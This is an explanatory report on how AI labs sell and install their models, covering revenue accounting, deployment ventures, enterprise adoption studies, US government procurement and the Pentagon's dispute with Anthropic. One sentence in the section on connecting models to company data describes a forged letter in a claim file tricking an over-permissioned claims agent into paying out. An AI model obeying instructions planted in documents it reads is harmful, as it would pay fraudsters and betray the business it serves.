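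Larger software companies have the same problem. Salesforce, Workday, ServiceNow and Microsoft all sell agent platforms that compete with Frontier, and they rely on the same consulting firms to install their software. Kahn reported that their shares had fallen in early 2026 because investors feared that customers would buy agents from the labs or use coding tools to write their own replacements. Yet OpenAI has since expanded its deal with Salesforce. At least for now, each side seems to need the other's customers or models more than it fears the competition.

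Cloud providers are in a stronger position than software companies because they can see what the labs charge. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud partners know its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how they allocate computing power and which models they promote. These partners also have their own models to promote. Google's model competes directly with Claude, and Amazon launched its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

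But Amazon also gains when Claude sells, because it takes a fee on the sale, rents computers to Anthropic and owns part of the company. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment than from its entire advertising business. Anthropic also owes Amazon $6.2 billion in interest-free loans, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). When the loans fall due, Amazon may recover the money by withholding sums it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Amazon therefore has little reason to make Claude hard to find in its catalogue. Software makers have a greater conflict of interest, because they usually own no such stake and an agent could replace their product altogether.

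### Booking $100 or $80

When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for a lab's model and the provider keeps $20, the lab can record the sale as $100 of revenue and a $20 expense (gross accounting) or as $80 of revenue (net accounting).

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Provider's cut, recorded as an expense | $20 | none |
| Left for the lab | $80 | $80 |

The lab has the same $80 either way, but its revenue looks 25% larger under gross accounting. American accounting rules allow both methods, depending on the lab's role in the sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor cited in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), says the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic claims both roles and books the full price. According to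 *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026), OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller on Azure and records only its own share of certain partner sales.

Net accounting can make steady use look like a decline. If a customer who paid the lab $100 directly moves the same work to a cloud provider that keeps $20, the lab's revenue falls to $80 with no change in tokens. Adding up different companies' revenue overstates customer spending. When a customer spends $100 through the provider, the total is $120 if the lab books $100 and the provider books its $20 cut, or $180 if the provider counts as the seller and books $100 while the lab books $80.

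OpenAI told investors and staff that gross accounting inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The claim is about right for annualized revenue, but the effect is small relative to the total. Marketplace sales were about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026. If the clouds still took 16 cents per dollar, they kept $1.25 billion, and Anthropic's revenue would have been $15.0 billion under net accounting instead of $16.3 billion, a difference of 8%. The fees matter more to Anthropic's margin. Anthropic records them as a selling expense, so they are not deducted from the 85% of revenue that remained after the cost of running its models. Deducting them would lower that share to about 78%.

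### How $70 billion became $50 billion

On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue (another name for run-rate revenue) had reached almost $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July, and that sales to businesses had more than doubled. Nine days later Mills corrected the figure to $50 billion. The $70 billion included partner sales at their full price because investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI has told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

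A cut of 20 cents per dollar cannot explain the $20 billion gap. Even if all $70 billion had come through partners, they would have had to keep 29% of it. OpenAI sells many ChatGPT subscriptions itself, so the partners' share of the remaining sales must be much higher. That would fit with Microsoft keeping everything it collects under its licence, though OpenAI has not published a breakdown.

The reported growth is more reliable than the reported level of revenue. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. That puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year. If OpenAI's annualized revenue rose by 70% over the quarter and ended at $50 billion, it began at about $29 billion, and the midpoint is also close to $40 billion. So the September report probably measured revenue the same way at both dates and overstated only the size of the business.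 A lab's growth rate is fairly safe to use as long as its accounting method and its mix of sales routes stay the same.

Growth then stopped, and annualized revenue was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below OpenAI's internal target. Forlini attributes this at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. People were still taking up AI, however, and one lab's revenue can stall while total use keeps rising if customers switch labs. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in the same period, Google's latest model was gaining market share, and Anthropic had added $10 billion of run-rate revenue in October alone.

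Annualizing revenue adds further uncertainty. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a year's usage projected from recent data. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation, and companies can extrapolate from as little as a single day. About 6% of OpenAI's total is advertising, which depends on what advertisers will pay as well as on how much people use ChatGPT. Someone who had judged the speed of adoption by OpenAI's revenue alone would have had to revise the level by 29% in October without any change in customer behavior.

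### Whether the lab knows who is using its model

The accounting test also matters for oversight, because the company that controls the relationship with a customer is usually best placed to know who the customer is. Anthropic's claim to be the seller on other companies' clouds implies that it has some control over those relationships. OpenAI's accounting for Azure sales implies that Microsoft has that control. But the accounting alone doesn't establish who can see a user's name or read the prompts, because a lab can set the price and be responsible for the service while only the cloud provider holds the customer's account details.

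When a company builds a lab's model into its own software, the lab may not know who is using it. A driver who reports an accident to the Travelers voice assistant is a customer of Travelers, which is a customer of OpenAI. Using an API doesn't by itself require Travelers to tell OpenAI who the driver is. That is harmless for a car accident, and usually good for privacy. It would matter more if someone used another company's product to get help with a cyberattack, because the lab might be able to block the software company's account but not identify the person behind the request.

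Public evidence about cloud sales is limited. Reporting on Anthropic's prospectus shows that cloud providers collect much of its revenue, but not what they tell Anthropic about the customers who pay it. It is unclear whether a lab could identify a suspicious customer on Bedrock or Azure by itself or would have to ask the cloud provider. Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules would be more useful to a regulator if Anthropic split it by sales channel. Even then, a low figure for cloud sales could mean either that those customers behave better or that Anthropic sees less of what they do.

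## Getting the models to work inside a company

A company that buys a model through any channel at first gets only access to it. OpenAI (2026) says more than a million businesses have adopted its products. Yet Arnaud Fournier, chief technology officer of OpenAI's installation company, says the gap between what models can do and how people use them has never been so large (Wall Street Journal, cited in 赵, *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*).

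One reason for the gap is that most tasks belong to a longer process. A claims handler at our insurer may use a chatbot to write a letter in five minutes instead of fifteen. If the letter then waits four days for a supervisor's approval, the policyholder notices no difference and the insurer has saved only ten minutes of the handler's time. To settle claims faster, the insurer has to change the process, which takes far more work than buying seats.

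### From a task to a working system

Installers start by choosing a task. OpenAI's installers study where AI could create the most value, then pick a few workflows with the customer's managers. For the insurer, small motor claims would be a sensible choice because they are numerous and staff can check the results. Managers often prefer something more visible. For *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA project, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 AI budget. At least half went to sales and marketing, although some of the largest savings the researchers documented were in the back office. A head of procurement at a drug company told them it was hard to justify a tool that made the team faster but didn't directly raise revenue or cut measurable costs.

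The company must next connect the model to its data and set its permissions. An AI agent handling insurance claims has to read the file, look up the policy and perhaps approve a payment, often in three different systems. It also needs its own access rights. If it inherits those of a senior handler, a forged letter in a claim file could trick it into paying out. Projects stall at this stage because company data is messier than the data in a demonstration. When the French retailer Fnac tested OpenAI's and Google's models for customer support, the agents kept mixing up serial numbers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic become AI consultants as enterprise customers struggle*, the system worked only after another AI company, AI21 Labs, helped.

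The insurer then needs quality tests, usually a set of past cases with known answers that it can rerun whenever someone changes the model or its instructions. BBVA AI Factory's *AI Evaluation in the Age of Agents* (2026) describes how the Spanish bank BBVA does this for Blue, its customer assistant. A second model checks first whether Blue should have answered, then whether the answer is relevant and comes from the bank's documents, and finally whether it is useful and free of contradictions. Each failure gets a label, so staff know what to fix. Staff also label or review the test conversations by hand. Many companies struggle with this step because the people who can recognise a right answer are the busy experts whose workload the system was supposed to reduce. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined 20 case studies with a survey of 86 practitioners, found that 74% relied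 mainly on human evaluation and that practitioners' biggest problem was reliability.

Redesigning the work is often harder than any of this. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) examined 51 successful deployments. In 77% of cases, the hardest part was managing change, fixing data or redesigning a process (MCPBundles, *Stanford Studied 51 Successful Enterprise AI Deployments*). One company's first attempt failed because it added AI to a hiring process that was already broken and didn't deal properly with bias. On the second attempt it mapped the process first, and screening time fell from three hours per role to three minutes (The People Space, *What 51 real AI deployments reveal about where value actually comes from*). The study included only successful deployments, so it can't be used to estimate how often redesigns fail.

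Someone also has to be responsible for the agent's errors. The insurer needs to know in advance who must notice if the agent underpays a claim and who can switch it off. According to OpenAI, the American bank BNY has one board that reviews the use of data, another that reviews systems before release, and a council for high-impact or novel cases. The Brazilian bank Itaú built a governance platform to support its customer assistant, which it first released to about 300,000 customers (OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026)). A project can wait a long time if nobody is willing to take responsibility for it. Companies usually compromise by keeping a person closely involved. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68% of agents ran for at most 10 steps before a human intervened, so the insurer's 40-step claims agent would have been unusual in 2025.

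Training is nominally the last step, though BBVA started with its senior leaders and trained 250 of them, including its chairman. OpenAI reports that 100,000 BBVA employees now have ChatGPT and more than 70% use it each week. At some other companies, staff ignore the new tool. Unwillingness to adopt new tools was the most common barrier in Challapally's survey, but employees sometimes had a practical reason. A corporate lawyer whose firm had paid $50,000 for contract software kept drafting in ChatGPT because the results were better.

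### Engineers inside the customer

Many companies can't do all this themselves, so they bring in forward-deployed engineers. The practice comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company that started out selling to American intelligence and military agencies. Its engineers worked at the customer's site, built software for the customer's particular problem, and reported what they learned to the product team. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* attributes the recent rush to copy Palantir to immature AI deployments and the difficulty of managing agents.

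OpenAI usually places one to five engineers with a customer for a few months to several years. They differ from ordinary consultants mainly because they work for the company that makes the model. They can learn what the next model will do well, design for it, and report failures to the people who train it. They also have a reason to recommend their employer's model.

The work itself is a large market. Companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, according to Fortune (2026). The work also leads to token sales. Once running, the insurer's claims agent would bring a lab about $620,000 a year at list prices for as long as it stayed in use.

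Engineers can't do everything a consultancy does. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner argues that the labs lack direct access to boards and top executives and can't advise them in depth on reorganising a business. OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards about AI strategy. It has also signed up consulting firms to help, which suggests it sees some truth in the criticism.

### The two ventures of May 2026

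Anthropic and OpenAI each announced an installation company within a week of each other.

| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 11 May 2026 | 4 May 2026, named in July |
| Initial money | More than $4bn | About $1.5bn |
| Control | OpenAI owns a majority | Standalone company led by three founding partners |
| Engineers | About 150 at first, later "hundreds" | About 160 in August |
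| Main customers | Large organisations | Mid-sized companies |

OpenAI's partners in the Deployment Company are 19 investment firms, consultancies and system integrators, led by the private-equity firm TPG. The consultancies include McKinsey and Capgemini. The first engineers were to come from Tomoro, a London consultancy founded in 2023 that OpenAI agreed to buy when it launched the Deployment Company. In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, for an undisclosed price. The purchase would bring its number of engineers into the hundreds (Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026)). Later that month, the company was still choosing its first customers.

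Ode's founding partners are Anthropic and two private-equity firms, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Other investors include Goldman Sachs, Apollo and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Ode grew out of Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May, and Fractional's founders now run Ode (Hellman & Friedman (2026)). Ode has since bought another consultancy (Hornstein, *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*). Anthropic says in *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) that it wants Ode to serve businesses such as community banks and regional health systems, which lack the staff to install AI themselves. Large consultancies already do that work for the biggest companies.

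#### Whether the owners steer their companies

Private-equity firms buy companies to make them more valuable and sell them, so each firm controls many potential customers. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. *Kirkland Advises Blackstone on Launch of Enterprise AI Services Firm with Anthropic* (2026), from Blackstone's lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis, says the initial customers include companies the investors own. One of these is Chamberlain, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers, where Ode's engineers work in teams of three on a home-security service. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*, reports that Chamberlain, whose owner helped found Ode, now forecasts that the service will earn $500 million a year by 2030, compared with an earlier ceiling of $160 million.

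So the investors steer their companies towards these ventures, at least by making introductions. Nothing public shows them forcing a company to buy. They probably could, given that Vista, another private-equity firm, requires each of its more than 85 companies to submit goals for generative AI and quantify the benefits (Bain & Company's *Global Private Equity Report*).

However, an owner has limited reason to push useless work on its own companies. Parekh puts each lead partner's contribution to Ode at around $300 million, or a fifth of the total. If Blackstone also gets about a fifth of the profits, each dollar that a company it fully owns wastes on Ode costs Blackstone a dollar and returns at most about 20 cents. The greater risk is that Blackstone's companies hire Ode without seriously considering a rival. Access to customers also doesn't guarantee results. BCG found that few private-equity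 firms could show meaningful returns from AI across many of their companies in 2025.

Both ventures are small compared with the market they describe. Ode's 160 engineers, working in teams of three, could serve about 53 customers at once. If the Deployment Company had 300 engineers in similar teams and each project took six months, it would need ten years to serve all of its partners' 2,000 businesses.

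### BBVA's credit-risk tool

BBVA is one of the few cases for which a figure is available. Its risk team had spent months building an application to analyse credit risk when an OpenAI engineer joined them. The engineer proposed a different design, in which some agents review what others produce. Accuracy rose from less than 60% to 80%, according to Fran Martínez López, who leads the transformation of BBVA's risk department.

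The tool's error rate fell by at least half, from more than 400 mistakes per 1,000 analyses to 200. The bank's own staff had already worked on the problem, so the engineer may have known something they didn't. But there was no control group. The improvement may have come from a better model released during the same months, or the team might have found the new design without the engineer.

A bigger problem is that López didn't say what counts as accurate. The 80% figure might be the share of cases in which the tool agreed with a human analyst, or the share of facts it extracted correctly from a company's accounts. If it is the share of borrowers whose repayment the tool predicted correctly, it could be worthless, because a program that approves everyone is right 80% of the time when 80% of borrowers repay. BBVA's tests for Blue separate different kinds of error, and a similar breakdown for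 the credit tool would resolve much of the uncertainty about what the figure means.

The figure also doesn't measure how much work the bank saves. An analyst has to check all 1,000 analyses if nobody knows which 200 are wrong, but can concentrate on 300 if the reviewing agents can pick out a doubtful group that contains nearly all the mistakes. The reviewing agents also use tokens, so the better design probably costs more to run.

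BBVA invested in the Deployment Company (American Banker's *What BBVA and Goldman Sachs get from their new bet on OpenAI*), so it is hardly an independent source. The case also isn't evidence of the Deployment Company's own record, because the engineer came from OpenAI's existing in-house programme. I think it is a good example of why expert help can matter, but weak evidence of how valuable that help is.

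### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

In August 2025, news outlets around the world reported that 95% of corporate AI pilots had failed to produce a measurable return. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, the NANDA report that also found many employees using personal chatbot accounts. Fortune (2025) noted that the claim had alarmed investors, although earlier surveys with similar results had not.

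Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They reported how many organisations got as far as each stage:

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organisation outside the table's last cell, including the 80% that never piloted a custom tool. Rob Wiblin, of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed out that a quarter of those that did run a pilot succeeded. That quarter is a share of organisations, not pilots, so a company with nine failed pilots and one success would presumably count as a success.

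The study also counted a custom tool as implemented only if users or executives thought it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that broke even would probably not have counted. The sample was tiny as well, since 5% of 52 organisations is two or three. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) complained that the team disclosed little about whom they had interviewed or how they had collected the data. Wiblin added that all four authors were working on AI agents, and that the report recommended agent frameworks, including NANDA itself, as a remedy. But Wiblin overstates the projects' success in saying that a quarter of custom projects rapidly turned a profit, because a gain in productivity alone was enough to qualify.

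Later evidence is more favourable but not much clearer. In October 2025, a Wharton study found that about 75% of enterprises already saw positive returns. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compares this result with the earlier one and warns readers about both. The two conflict less than they seem to, because a positive return is an easier test to meet than a marked and sustained effect. In 2026, Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold, which would be odd if nearly all their projects had failed. But many companies in Bain's survey still complained that they had not seen the value.

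The 95% figure is therefore useless as an estimate of the failure rate, then or now. The report's more modest finding, that chatbots spread easily in 2025 while custom systems often stalled, fits the rest of the evidence better.

### A bottleneck or a temporary aid

If installation needs scarce engineers, a new model may take years to change most firms, however good it is. Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, quoted by GIC, calls the shortage of skilled installers one of the most significant bottlenecks to adoption. Gray is selling a remedy for that shortage, but the NANDA interviews also suggest that installation slows adoption. The fastest mid-sized companies took about 90 days to go from a pilot to full use, while large enterprises took nine months or more. Customers who worked with outside partners reached deployment about twice as often as those who built alone, though the two groups may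 have differed in other ways.

The opposite view is that the engineers are compensating for weaknesses that better models will remove. Much of their work is writing code and tests, which agents already do. Agents could also work with old computer systems. Some bank employees still read a balance from a decades-old terminal and type it into a newer web form, and an agent that can operate both screens as they do needs no new connection between them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) presents a new kind of AI as an alternative to replacing old systems or connecting them one by one. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 70% of the systems used off-the-shelf models with written instructions and no retraining, so a better model could often replace the old one without much rebuilding.

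I think AI agents can remove most of the delay in the technical work, but much less of the delay elsewhere. An agent can connect to an insurer's claims system and draft the tests in days. It can also suggest a new way of handling claims, but it can't give itself authority to pay them or make the head of claims accept responsibility when it pays the wrong person. In the Stanford cases, the hardest part was usually of this kind, though that category also includes data quality, which agents can improve. As models get better, the delay will probably come less from engineering and more from management decisions, and a company that has already settled who is responsible will install its second system much faster than its first.

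The people who install AI may stay busy even if each project needs half as many engineer-hours, because projects that were too expensive before would become worth doing. So the number of forward-deployed engineers is a poor measure of whether the installation bottleneck is easing. The number of engineer-hours needed for each working system would be a better measure, but the labs don't publish it.

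Slow installation gives governments more time to prepare only for uses that require a company to install the model. Before a bank can use a model to approve loans, it has to connect the model to its data, test it and get approval from its committees. But a person can start using a chatbot or a coding agent on a personal account the day it is released.

### What it costs to leave

API customers can switch labs easily, but switching becomes much harder once a model is installed inside a company. By the time the insurer's claims agent works, its instructions are tailored to one model, its permissions may be set up in one lab's platform, and the staff have learned where it makes mistakes. A chief information officer at a financial company told the NANDA team that after a firm has trained a system on its workflows, "the switching costs become prohibitive". Seventeen procurement and IT leaders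 told the team in 2025 that several enterprises would lock in suppliers within about 18 months.

Marshall reports that in VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 52 of the 75 enterprises that had OpenAI's agent tools (69%) named OpenAI as their primary platform for coordinating agents. Of the 45 that had Anthropic's, 17 (38%) named Anthropic. The 169 qualified respondents chose to take part, so the samples weren't random, and companies that use both labs' tools appear in both groups. Even with random samples of this size, the plausible range for the true share would be 58% to 79% for OpenAI and 25% to 52% for Anthropic.

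The ranking of platforms also changes too fast to reflect companies actually switching. Microsoft led in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Large companies don't rebuild their agents every month, so most of the change must come from differences in who answered the survey. The difference between 69% and 38% may be real, but it doesn't measure lock-in, because VentureBeat asked which platform was primary and didn't ask what it would cost to leave.

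Buyers seem more worried about inflexibility than about lock-in. When asked for their main concern about letting a model provider coordinate their agents, 28% chose inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% chose lock-in. Many were still considering their options. Of 121 enterprises that named platforms they were considering for the next year, 36 named Anthropic and 41 named OpenAI.

Dependence on one supplier matters most when the supplier changes its terms. Parekh reports that Anthropic requires business customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across several requests. OpenAI is developing a system that would detect misuse without keeping the data. An insurer that had built its claims agent on Claude and could not accept the 30-day requirement would have to stay on a less capable model or switch suppliers.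 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warns companies that the labs will absorb their data and eventually compete with them. Palantir sells itself as a protective layer between companies and the labs, so its customers may end up depending on Palantir instead.

The choice of installer also affects how hard it is to switch models later. Ode prefers Claude but will use rival models where Claude can't do the job, according to *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI describes its engineers as connecting customers to OpenAI's models. With either installer, the insurer can protect itself by owning the tests. If it has 2,000 past claims with agreed answers, it can run a rival's model on them in an afternoon and find out how much accuracy it would lose by switching. Without them, it would have to repeat much of the original installation to learn whether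 switching was worthwhile.

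## Selling to governments

Our insurer bought its first seats on a company card and left the legal review until later. A public agency has less freedom, because it usually has to give suppliers a fair chance to compete and needs proof that a cloud service is secure before putting government data on it. Both requirements take time to meet, and in 2025 and 2026 the United States tried to speed up both.

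### How an American agency buys a model

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the federal government. Its Multiple Award Schedule is a long-term contract that lets agencies order from vendors GSA has already approved, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. An agency that uses it can skip much of the work of vetting a vendor and negotiating terms. A lab can also sell through a reseller's schedule contract. When GSA arranged a $1 price for Claude in 2025, agencies could get it only from Carahsoft, a reseller with its own schedule contract.

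Agencies use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to share one security review of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. FedRAMP High covers the most sensitive unclassified data, and the military adds its own "impact levels." Claude reached FedRAMP High and military impact levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Classified work needs a separate clearance, which Anthropic received after 18 months of vetting.

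An agency whose software already runs on Amazon's or Google's cloud can use Claude there, since both services hold the High authorisation for it. But each approval covers a particular product, so agencies can get features later than companies. Anthropic's government product, which includes coding and office agents, became generally available at the High level on 30 September 2026, according to the company's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). Four weeks later, Claude Enterprise, the version that businesses buy, was still under review for the lower Moderate level.

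The White House Office of Management and Budget writes the rules that agencies follow when they buy and use AI. In April 2025 it issued two memos, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing. Under M-25-21, an agency's staff must test an AI system and assess its likely effects before letting it shape a high-impact decision, such as whether someone gets a benefit. Under M-25-22, officials must write contracts that protect their agencies from lock-in to one supplier and stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

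GSA has removed much of the bargaining. Under a programme called OneGov, it negotiates one price with a software maker for the whole government, so an agency only has to place an order. When GSA announced a new OpenAI deal in 2026, Laura Stanton, who runs its purchasing service, said agencies had wanted to try AI "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". FedRAMP has also opened a faster route called 20x, which relies more on automated checks, and Claude Enterprise is going through it. The agency's own work hasn't become much shorter, because it still has to install the model much as a company would and run the tests that M-25-21 requires.

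### From one dollar to a discount on tokens

In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would sell ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency. Within a week, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government at the same price. Google then offered a lower price than either company.

| Offer | Price | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | $1 per agency | ChatGPT Enterprise |
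| Anthropic, August 2025 | $1 per organisation, later $1 per user | Extended to 31 October 2026 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Due to end on 15 November 2026 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 50% off tokens | 27 months, no minimum spend |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 40% off tokens | No minimum spend |

The $1 offers were limited trials. Carahsoft's purchase guide advertised Anthropic's "frontier models", but its conditions restricted agencies to Haiku and Sonnet, the two cheaper model families, and left out Opus. Access was to end along with the price on 10 August 2026, so an agency whose staff had come to rely on Claude would need a new budget or an extension by then. Anthropic extended the offer, which by September had become $1 per user, and then extended it again until the end of October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). At that point, Google's was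 the only other OneGov deal about to expire (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*). Google later extended its offer too.

The agreements that replaced these trials charge for use. Anthropic's agreement takes 40% off Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, and state, local and tribal governments can get the same terms. During the trials, a benefits agency might have paid $1 for a year of chat. If it now ran an agent like the insurer's, which uses $3.40 of tokens per case at list prices, a million cases a year would cost about $2 million with the discount.

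Consumption pricing is manageable if the agency knows how many cases to expect, but general use by staff is harder to forecast. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, writes that consumption pricing replaces one cost problem with another, and cites a Forrester analyst's warning that a few power users can run up a large share of the bill. A company that overspends can move money from elsewhere, but a federal agency works within amounts that Congress has approved for the year, so it may have to cut off staff access in August to stay within budget until the new fiscal year starts in October.

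The lab should do well from the new terms. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If government work costs the same to serve, selling it at 60% of the usual price would still leave the lab 45 cents, after serving costs, for each dollar it would normally charge.

Anthropic estimates that the agreement will save the government $1 billion. At a 40% discount, this implies that the government will pay $1.5 billion for use worth $2.5 billion at list prices, over a period that Anthropic doesn't give. GSA credits its earlier AI deals with savings of about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million federal employees they covered. Both figures overstate the savings, because many agencies would have bought fewer licences, or none, at full price.

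### Why a lab would sell for a dollar

Feiner's *AI companies are chasing government users with steep discounts* describes the offers as a familiar software strategy of winning users first with low prices. Cheap access builds habits, and civil servants who have used one assistant for a year will have the same reasons as companies to keep it. Wilkinson reports that agencies were already dealing with dependence on promotional prices when the deals came up for renewal.

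Having a government as a customer also helps a lab sell to others. A hospital or bank that hesitates over security can see that a product has passed FedRAMP High, and the lab can tell other governments that the US government uses it. Government sales give the lab influence too, because officials who write AI policy will know best the products they use themselves. But that influence has limits. About six months after GSA announced Anthropic's $1 deal, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

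Near-zero prices also make competition less fair for smaller companies, though the largest ones clearly undercut one another. A smaller company with a better tool for, say, processing visa applications can't afford to give it away for a year. When the trial ends, an agency compares that company's unfamiliar product with one that thousands of its staff already use. GSA has invited more AI companies to join OneGov, but this helps only those that can match the terms. Agencies may also make later purchases without rival bids, as the Department of Health and Human Services did when it gave Anthropic a sole-source award. FedScoop, which published Wilkinson's article, was still reporting questions about that award in late October.

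The argument for the trials is that an agency that has never used a model can't write a sensible specification for one, and might sign a five-year contract after seeing only a demonstration. A cheap one-year trial lets the agency find out what it needs. But it will learn this only if it tests several products and records the results, since handing out accounts mainly shows that staff like having them.

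### How much civil servants and soldiers use it

The 3.5 million employees in GSA's figure have access to AI tools, but many may never have opened them. Anthropic's figures better reflect use. It says about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, weekly users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and October 2026, and use across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. It doesn't publish the numbers behind these multiples, so an eightfold rise could be from 1,000 people to 8,000 or from 50,000 to 400,000. Nearly all of the growth also took place while agencies could pay $1. The 2027 figures will be a much better guide to how much agencies value Claude, because agencies will then be paying for every token.

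The largest published count of government users is for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for AI models. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to a headline in Nextgov/FCW (2026). The Pentagon has roughly three million uniformed and civilian staff, so more than half may have used the platform. The count may include people who logged in only once.

Most evidence on how heavily governments use AI comes from small pilots. Utah gave Claude Code to 34 developers in ten state agencies, and after four weeks 71% of them said they had saved at least 20 hours, or about an eighth of their working time. The developers estimated their own savings and Anthropic published the result, so it is best read as a sign that they liked the tool.

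### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI, as Elon Musk's lab was then called, received agreements with the same limit that summer. The agreements didn't commit the Pentagon to spend anything. Even if it had spent the full $200 million on Anthropic, that would have averaged $100 million a year, little more than Anthropic took in every half day in the third quarter of 2026.

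Anthropic supplied the US military with a special version of Claude, called Claude Gov, on looser terms than it gives companies. The military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the military typed.

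In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

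Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This could have been much more damaging than losing the contract, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. Applied literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing power and from the cloud marketplaces that bring in about half its revenue.

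Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management complied at once by blocking Claude, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed the next week. On 4 March, Anthropic received two letters making the designation official, each under a different law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The same morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

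### What each side argues

The Pentagon mainly argues that decisions about the use of force belong to elected leaders and the officers under them, who answer for those decisions and are already limited by law. On this view, a supplier that adds its own limits gains a say in military operations without answering to anyone for the outcome. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander might not have time to do that during an operation.

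Michael also argued in his memo that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, so the military would be depending on a black box from a company that had grown hostile, criticised the military in the press and questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming critical to military missions while keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

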